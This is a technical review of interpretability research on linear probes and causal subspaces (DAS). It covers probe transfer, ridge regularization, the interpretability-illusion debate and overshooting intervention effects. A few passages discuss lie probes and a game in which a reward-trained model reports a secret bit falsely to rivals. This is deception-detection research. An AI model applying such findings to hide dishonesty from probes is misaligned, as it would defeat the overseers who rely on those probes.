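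Truth probes can transfer to some extent from supplied statements to a model's own answers. Bao and colleagues trained a probe only on supplied statements and used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe kept 80% of the answers, and 64% of these were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. This implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct.

The measured truth direction can also vary with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the new probes for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones, but the old probes' performance fell sharply only at certain layers. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar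 in the middle ones. But each angle is between two vectors computed from a single statement, so noise can keep the average angle large even if the underlying direction doesn't change.

Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), lie probes for a small Qwen model transferred perfectly between geography, science and history at middle depths, and one of these transfers had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the surface form of the answers. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes a useful control, which is to measure how well simple features of the text predict the label and credit the probe only with what it adds beyond them.

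### What counts as one concept

Even with perfect labels, it can be unclear what a probe detects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play this game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

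The model therefore still had the true bit, but the prompt states it, so the second probe may only be reading a copy. In four of the reward-trained models, the weights of the two kinds of probe had cosines of 0.53–0.59, higher than most of the values Azizian and colleagues report. Evidently, two probes can disagree on new inputs even when their cosine is above 0.5.

Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe can make a representation appear to change. With one system prompt, a probe refitted on conversations with allies scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe kept from another prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. This matters for another claim by Ying and colleagues, that training a model to be a chat assistant moves sycophancy away from other kinds of truth. Probes for four truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. Since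 they fitted separate probes for each version, the drop could reflect a change in the probes as well as in the representation.

The expectation-inverted dataset has a similar ambiguity. The probe trained on it scored 0.28 on ordinary factual statements, as expected given that true statements in this dataset are labelled as lies. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.72. A joint probe has to score true statements higher than false ones in ordinary prompts and lower after the instruction to be dishonest. No weighted sum of literal truth and the presence of that instruction can do both. The joint probe must use something else, perhaps whether a statement is what the user asked for, or a truth direction that appears only under that instruction. Its output on this dataset would be right for detecting violated expectations but wrong for detecting false statements.

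## Comparing probe directions with causal directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, stresses that a probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many equally accurate probes can point in different directions, so we can't tell from accuracy which direction, if any, the network uses.

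One approach is to fit one direction for reading a concept and another for changing the output, then compare the two. Emneby and colleagues compared directions from least-squares and ridge probes with those from DAS, which learns its direction from interventions. They also explain why least-squares probes tend to go wrong.

### Why least squares favors quiet directions

Take the principal components of the centered activations as axes, and let zᵢⱼ be the coordinate of example j on component i. A ridge probe for a centered target f minimizes

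Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Expanding the square produces terms that mix components, such as 2w₁w₂ Σⱼ z₁ⱼz₂ⱼ. These sums are all zero because principal components are uncorrelated, so we can solve for each weight separately. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

wᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ² − Σⱼ zᵢⱼfⱼ + λwᵢ = 0

Dividing by the number of examples n turns the first sum into the component's variance sᵢ² and the second into its covariance cᵢ with the target. This gives the formula quoted earlier:

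wᵢ = cᵢ / (sᵢ² + λ/n)

Even if a component is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a finite sample won't be exactly zero. Its size is typically about sᵢσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the target. With λ = 0, dividing by the component's variance, sᵢ², gives a weight of about σ/(sᵢ√n), which grows without limit as sᵢ approaches zero.

For example, suppose a probe predicts birth year, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, for 8,000 people. Component A has a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.3 with birth year, so its covariance with birth year is 0.6 and its least-squares weight is 0.15. Component B has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to birth year, but by chance it has a covariance of about 0.00011. Because its variance is only 0.0001, its weight is about 1.1, more than seven times A's. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to both variances, which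 reduces the weights to 0.11 for A and 0.00009 for B.

The penalty can also be too large, because the weights then follow the covariances, and chance covariances are largest for the components that vary most. In the birth-year data, the first principal component has a variance of 25,570, so chance alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8, three times that of component A. This may be why the ridge probe for birth year turns towards the DAS direction and then away from it as λ increases.

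### Belief states and birth years

Emneby and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer for which the right answer is known exactly. The network predicts symbols from a process that moves between three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are called the belief state, and since they sum to 1, they need only two dimensions. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the belief state on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols. They then pushed the activations towards 496 target beliefs and compared the network's predictions with the predictions each belief implies.

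The birth-year experiment in Llama-2-7B used the coordinate swap described earlier and scored it by the squared difference between the model's expected decade and the source's. The table gives the results for both experiments. "Probe loss" is the error in reading the concept, and "intervention loss" is the error in the output after an edit. Each ridge probe shown is the one with the lowest intervention loss. For the toy transformer, each angle is the larger of the two principal angles between planes.

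| Network | Direction | Angle to DAS | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 89.8° | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| | Ridge | 28.9° | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 |
| | DAS | 0° | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 84.7° | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| | Ridge | 26.3° | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| | DAS | 0° | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

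In both networks, the least-squares probe predicts the concept best but works worst for intervention. On Llama, intervening with it gives a loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention. DAS shows the opposite pattern. Because birth year has a variance of 1 here, its probe loss of 0.69 means the DAS coordinate explains only 31% of the variation in birth year, compared with 75% for the ridge probe.

The closeness of the ridge and DAS directions is the more surprising result, because ridge probes are fitted only to predict the target. The 26.3-degree angle between them has a cosine of 0.90, so 80% of the ridge direction's squared length lies along the DAS direction.

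### How strong is the evidence?

Ordinary overfitting explains most of the least-squares failure on Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe to 80% of the people, its loss was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, standard least-squares theory predicts that the loss will be about 1/(1 − 0.64)², or 7.7, times as large on new data, which nearly matches the observed increase. The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing the least-squares probe on new people would have revealed the problem without an intervention.

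The toy transformer is better evidence that a probe can decode information from directions the model doesn't use. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe still decoded the belief state about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet steering with it had almost no effect. One component holds 91.5% of this probe's squared weight and has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. That variance may be rounding error, because layer normalization can hold one direction constant.

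However, the interventions moved activations much less along the least-squares directions. Given the variances in the table, two people's coordinates typically differ by about 0.2 along the least-squares direction for birth year and 4.1 along the DAS direction, so swapping them moves the activation about 20 times as far along the DAS direction. The swap is a reasonable test of whether the model uses the variation that normally occurs along a direction, but it doesn't show that a larger push would fail. The least-squares direction has a cosine of 0.09 with the DAS direction, so a long enough push along it would probably change the answer.

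Cutting the loss from 13.7 to 6.4 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Without an edit, the model answers for the base, whose decade is unrelated to the source's, so the loss is roughly the variance of the sources' decades plus the variance of the model's answers. If the two are equal, each is about 6.9, and an edit that made the model give the average decade for everyone would cut the loss to 6.9. Emneby and colleagues also plot the change in the model's answer against the expected change, but both depend on the base's decade, so even a constant answer would produce a correlation. A stricter test would use base people born in the same decade and check whether the edited answers track the sources' decades. The toy transformer result doesn't have this problem, because the ridge probe's loss is about 110 times smaller than the least-squares probe's.

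Many components that are inert individually could still be effective in combination. To test this, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search for an effective direction among only the components with the most least-squares weight. They found none in either network. The seven components searched in the toy transformer account for over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight, but the 100 searched in Llama account for only 34.8%, so an effective combination could still exist among the rest.

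The results come from one language model and cover regression on numerical targets, not the logistic probes that most researchers use. λ was also chosen using interventions, so the ridge probe wasn't found by reading activations alone, although choosing among about a dozen probes leaves little room to fit the intervention data. Without repeated DAS fits, we can't tell whether the 26.3-degree angle reflects a real difference or just the variation between estimates of the same direction.

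Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the least-squares weights into a pattern. That wouldn't give a new candidate here, because it returns the same vector of covariances that ridge probes approach as λ grows. This direction is about as close to DAS as the best ridge probe in the toy transformer, but further away on Llama.

### Recognizing a made-up country

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly distinguished invented places and people from real ones, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the difference in means between invented and real cases made the model refuse less often.

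Galeone and colleagues compared a refusal direction with two directions for detecting invented names. The first, a difference in means, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. The second, built from the output vectors of words that often begin a cautious answer, had a cosine of 0.12. Across four models, this second cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20, and it was the same before and after instruction tuning. They interpret this as a small but real alignment that the model learns in pretraining.

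The overlapping word lists are a simpler explanation. Each direction is the average vector of one list minus the average of another. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", but one promotes "It" while the other suppresses it. If the vectors of different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.05/√(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11. The cosine is probably stable across models because the lists are the same each time.

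The two directions also represent different things. Someone can know that Norlandia doesn't exist and still play along, so we shouldn't expect "this is invented" and "refuse to answer" to be one direction, however the model works. However, a follow-up test shows that a small refusal component can matter. Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal, which by the published cosine puts about 14% of its squared length along the refusal direction. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals on a harder set of invented facts from 13% to 60%, with false refusals on 1.8% of real questions.

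They also tried to find a case where detection and control coincide. The model normally wraps data in code-block markers. Adding the output vector for an opening brace minus the output vector for the marker removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions did. The same difference vector detects which format the model is about to use. But a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to it, so even in this case the cosine between separately estimated directions would not have predicted control. The intervention is also close to editing the output directly, since it adds a difference between output vectors in the last few layers.

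### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even if a probe direction affects the output, that effect might come from a small part of what the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B on prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's vector aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

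They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| Features that contribute most to the reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% | 16% |
| Random features | under 1% | 0.2% |

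Removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the direction's causal effect is concentrated in these features. The last column casts doubt on this conclusion, because removing the features changed the probe's reading by only 5%, so most of what they removed lies outside the probe direction. If the features' effect depended on the coordinate along that direction, a 5% change shouldn't alter two-thirds as many answers as eliminating the coordinate. The features that contribute most to the reading, which were chosen by both alignment and how strongly they fire, are a better candidate for where the direction's effect is concentrated. Removing them changed nearly as many answers as removing the direction.

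These changes may also have little to do with truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Some of this imbalance arises because the model's original answer was "True" for 710 of the statements, but the removal still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. Feature activations in this autoencoder are never negative, so removing a feature that is often active subtracts a nearly constant vector. A vector that made "True" a less likely answer to every statement would have much the same effect.

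The study also provides limited evidence about logistic probes, which Emneby and colleagues' theory doesn't cover. Across four levels of regularization, a logistic probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. At the strongest level, their overlap with the unregularized probe's top 30 was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

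### Probes confined to directions that affect the output

If probes waste weight on directions that do nothing, we can forbid those directions in advance. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried this for 50 concepts in four models. For a small push v, they write the change in the probability of a concept's words as a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much v changes the model's output at all.
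- Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more or less likely.
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes v makes and the words that express the concept.

Capacity is √(vᵀGv), where G = JᵀFJ. J again converts a change in the activation into changes in the logits, and F is the covariance matrix that determines how those changes affect the next-word probabilities. A typical activation had high capacity in only about 23–47 directions, around 1% of the total, and these directions varied with the context.

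Shafran and Geva built a "causal probe" by averaging G over many activations and output positions, taking the 128 directions with the highest capacity, and training a probe that could use only those. The median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median steering score, which combines how clearly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. They chose the best steering strength separately for each method, so stronger steering doesn't explain the gains on its own.

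This supports the idea that ordinary probes use directions with little effect on the output. The practical benefit of causal probes is smaller than it appears from these percentages, because they often performed about as well as a difference in means, which takes less compute and requires no gradients.

The most effective direction for a concept varies with the context, which complicates any comparison with a single causal direction. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine below 0.2. This could partly be an artifact, since the formula for the best direction divides by capacity and can put large weights on directions that barely matter. But the directions also transferred poorly to other contexts, keeping less than 10% of their alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. DAS has to find one subspace that works on average over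 all its training pairs, so its result may not be the best direction for any particular prompt.

### How DAS compares with other methods

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues scores methods by how well they find the part of an activation that carries a given variable, such as the country a city is in or the position of the right answer in a list. It compares DAS with methods that select individual neurons, principal components or autoencoder features, and with a baseline that swaps the whole activation. Averaged over layers, DAS scored best in 19 of 20 combinations of task, model and variable. For the country variable in Gemma-2, for example, DAS scored 57%, selected neurons 53% and the whole activation 49%.

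DAS's lead is smaller if we compare each method at its best layer. Another method then did better than DAS in 5 of the 18 combinations scored by accuracy. In four of these, the variable was the answer itself, and swapping the whole activation scored 99–100% because there was nothing else to preserve.

Mueller and colleagues don't find the success of DAS surprising, since it is the only method in the comparison that learns its directions from the causal hypothesis. The others only select from directions that already exist. The benchmark leaves out linear probes, so it doesn't show whether a well-regularized probe would do as well. *CausalGym* (2024) is more relevant to this question because it compares probes, differences in means, principal components and DAS using the same interventions on grammatical tasks.

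DAS doesn't set an upper limit on scores either. In a follow-up competition, non-linear extensions raised the average score for countries in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). On the "carry the one" variable, one of the extensions scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

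### A procedure for comparing a probe with a causal subspace

Suppose we have a learned direction p and a candidate causal subspace with orthonormal basis U and rank k. The results above suggest the following steps.

1. Fit p and U on separate data, and keep a third set for testing. Split by entity, so that no person's name appears in two sets, and choose the layer, λ and k without using the test set.

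2. Choose the measure in advance. The projection share is a natural choice because the interventions use the same coordinates. Say whether p is a probe's raw weights or has been converted into a displacement, since the two can give very different shares.

3. Compare the result with the random baseline, k/d. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the base-2 logarithm of the ratio to this baseline, so that each unit is a doubling, and subtract the score of a probe trained on random labels. The second control matters because even meaningless probes can favor some directions over others.

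4. Estimate a ceiling by fitting p and U again on new samples, with new random starting points for U. If two DAS subspaces share only half their squared length, a projection share of 0.5 between the probe and one of them is no evidence that the probe found something different.

5. Split p into the part inside the subspace, UUᵀp, and the part outside, p − UUᵀp. Steer with each part separately, first at the length it has within p and then with both at equal length. Include random vectors of the same lengths.

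6. Measure the intended change and at least one output that should stay the same, such as the country of birth when the edit targets the year.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a similar split to study the error left by sparse autoencoders, adding back either the part along one direction or the part perpendicular to it. Because a single direction might leave relevant components in the perpendicular part, the study also varies the size of the subspace and the strength of each part. Both checks would also be useful here.

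In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove a subspace for correct answers and find that a probe's accuracy falls to chance. They treat this as a test of whether the subspace is necessary, but it shows only that the probe depends on it. To show that the network also depends on it, we would have to see the network's answers get worse after the removal.

The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern, assuming that the effects are larger than those of random vectors and that swapping the whole subspace works on the test set.

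| Projection share | Part inside changes the output | Part outside changes the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | Yes | No | The probe and the causal method found the same thing. |
| Low | Yes | No | The probe reads mostly from directions the network doesn't use, but contains a small effective part. |
| Any | No | Yes | The subspace misses a direction that affects the output, or the outside part acts through another concept. |
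| Any | Yes | Yes | The concept occupies more dimensions than the subspace, or the network can be moved through several pathways. |
| Any | No | No | The push is too weak, or the probe misses the effective directions within the subspace. |

When the outside part has an effect, the outputs that should stay the same can help distinguish between the explanations. If pushing along the outside part changes a person's birth year but not their country, the subspace is probably too small, and refitting U with a higher rank should move some of the effect inside. If the country changes as well, the outside part is more likely to be a general disturbance.

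The least-squares probe for birth year would probably fit the second row. Its angle to the DAS direction is 84.7 degrees, which gives a projection share of only 0.0085, but that is still 35 times the random baseline of 1/4,096. The inside part is only 9% as long as the whole vector, so a test at its natural length alone could miss its effect. At equal length, the inside part would be the DAS direction, up to sign, and should work as well as DAS does. If the other 99% of the squared length had no effect at any reasonable strength, we could say that the probe reads birth year mostly from directions the model doesn't use, which the angle alone can't establish.

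## Whether a learned causal subspace shows what the network does

The procedure above tests a probe against a candidate causal subspace, usually one learned with DAS. This test is fair only if the subspace reflects how the network works. Swapping the subspace changes the output, but DAS selected it for that effect, and swapping a direction can change the output for more than one reason.

### Reading from one unit and writing to another

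An interchange along a unit vector v uses v twice, first to read the difference between source and base and then to write it into the base. If v has two parts, the difference can come from one part while the effect on the output comes from the other.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network in which this happens. For an input number x, the hidden units and the output are

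h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that the output would respond to it, but it stays at zero for every input. The vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units and leaves out the third. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along v changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if v carried the number. Swapping the first or the second unit alone would leave the output at 1.

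In language models, they expect this mainly in the MLP layers, which pass each token's activation through a wide set of neurons. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but returns only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. (The argument about equivalent steering vectors also needed such dimensions, but it didn't establish that they exist.)

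Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave the milk to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part. They trained one DAS direction on that MLP's neurons and another on the full activation after layer 8, then compared four swaps for each. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

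| What they swapped | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Full activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction activates a pathway that is normally inactive. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

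The direction in the full activation passes the same checks. Every part of that activation connects to at least one later component, so they defined the connected part as whatever three of the later name-copying heads read. This direction also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts those heads' attention between the two names. They therefore don't reject DAS, but they want evidence about the mechanism as well as a successful swap.

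### Is it an illusion?

A few weeks later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the mechanism and agree that it will be common in MLPs, but object to the word "illusion". Inputs naturally make activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good representation should avoid those directions.

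Their main argument is that the check also rejects the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the change is a fifth of the original.

This result depends on leaving the vector short. Swapping along the subspace it spans means scaling it to length 1, which restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss worse, but here it removes the loss. The check still fails after rescaling, because the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction then has the full effect too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit. The check therefore can't identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling,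 and the results from GPT-2 are better evidence.

A deeper reason for the toy example's ambiguity is that the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) contribute x, −x and x to the output. Wu and colleagues point out that a network computing x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and the algebra doesn't determine which copy is the real one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, however, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with activations from other parts of the model, so the distinction between the directions is less arbitrary there.

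Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They warn that a preference can halve without mattering, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds would leave about 6 to 1, so the direction had a substantial effect, though it was rarely large enough to change the answer.

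Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer for that pair, so it may not represent anything more general. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

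Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case of this kind as evidence of "latent causal structure". That description is reasonable if we want to know what the later layers could do with an unusual activation. But the dormant unit is zero on every input, so it can't explain how the network produces its ordinary outputs. To judge whether a probe reads what the network uses, we need a standard based on the network's ordinary computation.

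### When a part does more than the whole

In both columns of the table, a single direction had a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. This was true even of the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

Let D be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. They measure the output as the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, swapping along a unit vector d changes it by

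(wᵀd)(dᵀD)

and swapping the whole activation changes it by wᵀD. If we divide activation space into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

Suppose w and D have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, with D = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.87). The whole swap has an effect of cos 60° = 0.5. The direction midway between them, d = (0.87, 0.5), is 30 degrees from each, so swapping along it has an effect of cos² 30° = 0.75. Swapping along the remaining direction has an effect of −0.25. The swap along d adds (0.75, 0.43), which moves the activation along the second coordinate even though the source and the base don't differ there. The rest of the swap, (0.25, −0.43), would undo that movement.

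In general, if the angle between w and D is θ, the midway direction has the largest effect of any single direction. Relative to the whole, it is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 90 degrees, swapping the whole has no effect, but swapping along the midway direction still has half the maximum effect possible for vectors of those lengths. This is the same geometry as combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. However, an illusion as Makelov and colleagues define it needn't have a larger effect than the whole. In their toy network, swapping along the illusory direction and swapping all three units both move the output to 5.

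This also affects how we should compare directions. D is the kind of displacement a difference in means estimates, and w is the direction the later layers read. A DAS direction has to overlap with both, so training that rewards a larger effect pulls it toward a direction between them. When w and D are 80 degrees apart, the direction midway between them has a cosine of 0.77 with each. A difference in means could then have a cosine of 0.77 with the DAS direction even if both were estimated without noise and the concept moved activations along a single line.

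### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output for the last token, where the right reference is known exactly. The rest of the model's computation depends only on this activation, so replacing the whole activation with the source's reproduces the source's output. They call the resulting change the total effect.

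DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling until the source's answer has a probability of 1. If the model itself gives that answer a probability of 0.8, raising it above 0.8 still lowers the loss. Some direction could exceed the total effect in 1,124 combinations of task and model, and the learned direction significantly exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The learned direction's median effect was 1.64–3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

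They then trained DAS from the same starting directions to minimize the squared difference from the total effect. The effects of the resulting directions differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. Since only the objective had changed, the excess must come mostly from the cross-entropy objective.

In tasks with two possible answers, the angle between w and D also predicted the largest achievable effect before any training, with a median error of 2.1–5.6% depending on the model. At the median angle of 79.7 degrees, the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times the whole effect.

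The excess persists under ordinary controls. It appeared on new prompts in 223 of 224 combinations from *RAVEL*. It also appeared when grammatical number was the only difference between base and source, so an opposing effect from a second property doesn't explain it. A direction can therefore pass a test of generalization to new inputs even if its effect is exaggerated.

### Effects where the whole activation has none

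An activation at one token inside the network is only one of several routes to the output, so the effect of swapping the whole activation has to be measured as a reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy DAS with this full swap in the six smallest models, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence part. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them (about 90%).

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with one other part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these locations was 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%. The upper end of the confidence interval for the whole-activation effect was usually about 0.1% of the total effect, so the whole-activation effects were close to zero and not just poorly measured.

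Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. In one example, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it," swapping the full activation at "cherished" in layer 10 produces 9% of the total effect, while swapping only the DAS direction produces 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values for the base input, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. The learned edit makes the last token attend to "cherished" more than it would after an ordinary change of input.

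CDAS, a 2026 variant of DAS, is designed to avoid such overshooting. It minimizes the difference, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the next-word probabilities after the swap and those for the source, whereas DAS maximizes the probability of the source's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CDAS works well at the last layer, where the median effect in each model was 0.91–1.06 times the total effect.

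It works less well earlier in the network. Of the 4,630 locations where the whole activation had no significant positive effect, cross-entropy DAS moved the output at 4,300 and CDAS at 3,720. CDAS is trained to match the source's full output even where the activation contributes almost nothing to it. Training with squared error has the same problem when the target is the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the target to the measured effect of the whole activation at each location, the results stayed close to that value.

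This shows that the objective controls the size of a learned effect, but not that the corrected direction is right. In the 60-degree example, swapping along either D or w gives exactly 0.5, the same as the whole.

### What CausalGym's ranking measures

*CausalGym* ranks methods by how far their interventions shift the log-odds on 29 grammatical tasks. For each method, it takes the score from the highest-scoring part of the sentence at each layer, then averages over layers. DAS ranked first, ahead of probes and differences in means, but its score was also a median of 2.1–3.1 times the score for swapping the whole activation, depending on model size. Its higher score therefore may not mean that it locates grammatical concepts better than the other methods do.

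Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the published code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, differences in means and probes scored about as high as the whole activation on those tasks, while DAS still scored well above it. When they rebuilt the comparison in six models, almost all of DAS's lead over the whole activation came from scoring higher at the same locations, so DAS hadn't found better places to intervene.

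*CausalGym* also measures selectivity by subtracting a method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. By this measure, DAS beat swapping the whole activation on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. DAS ranks highly in the benchmark mostly because it is trained to produce large effects. Some of the benchmark's other conclusions are better supported. For example, the route it describes for words such as "ever", which need a negative word earlier in the sentence, also appears when Tanyel and Ayvaz swap whole activations in Pythia-1B.

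Another published score above 100% may be noise. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports 109.8% for a DAS direction at a location where swapping the whole activation gives exactly 100%. A repeat with three starting points gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports a learned effect:

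1. Swap the whole activation at the same location, alone and together with one other part of the sentence. Choose the better of these on training data and measure its effect on test data.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If only the learned direction has an effect, don't treat it as evidence that the network uses that location.

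They also recommend repeating the swap with attention frozen. The table gives their results for the film review, as fractions of the total effect.

| Location | Learned direction | Whole activation | Ratio | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
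| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| Last token, final layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The second row is the kind of result we would hope for. The third and fourth would be misleading without the reference.

The check works only when the correct answer after the swap is the source's own answer. In the earlier addition task, swapping the carry should give 32, but swapping the whole activation could at best give the source's own sum, 77, so it can't serve as a reference. It also can't serve as one in tests that require other attributes to stay unchanged. The check can detect an exaggerated effect, but a ratio near 1 doesn't show that the network uses the direction, because an illusion can also produce that ratio, as in the toy network.

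### Do restarts find the same direction?

A standard should also give similar results when repeated. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Qwen2.5-7B decides which of two numbers is larger. They trained the direction for the first number at layer 13 from two starting points. For two-digit numbers, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and swapping along either produced the predicted answer 94% of the time on new examples. For three-digit numbers, the cosine similarity was 0.82, and swapping produced the predicted answer 86% of the time along one direction and 80% along the other.

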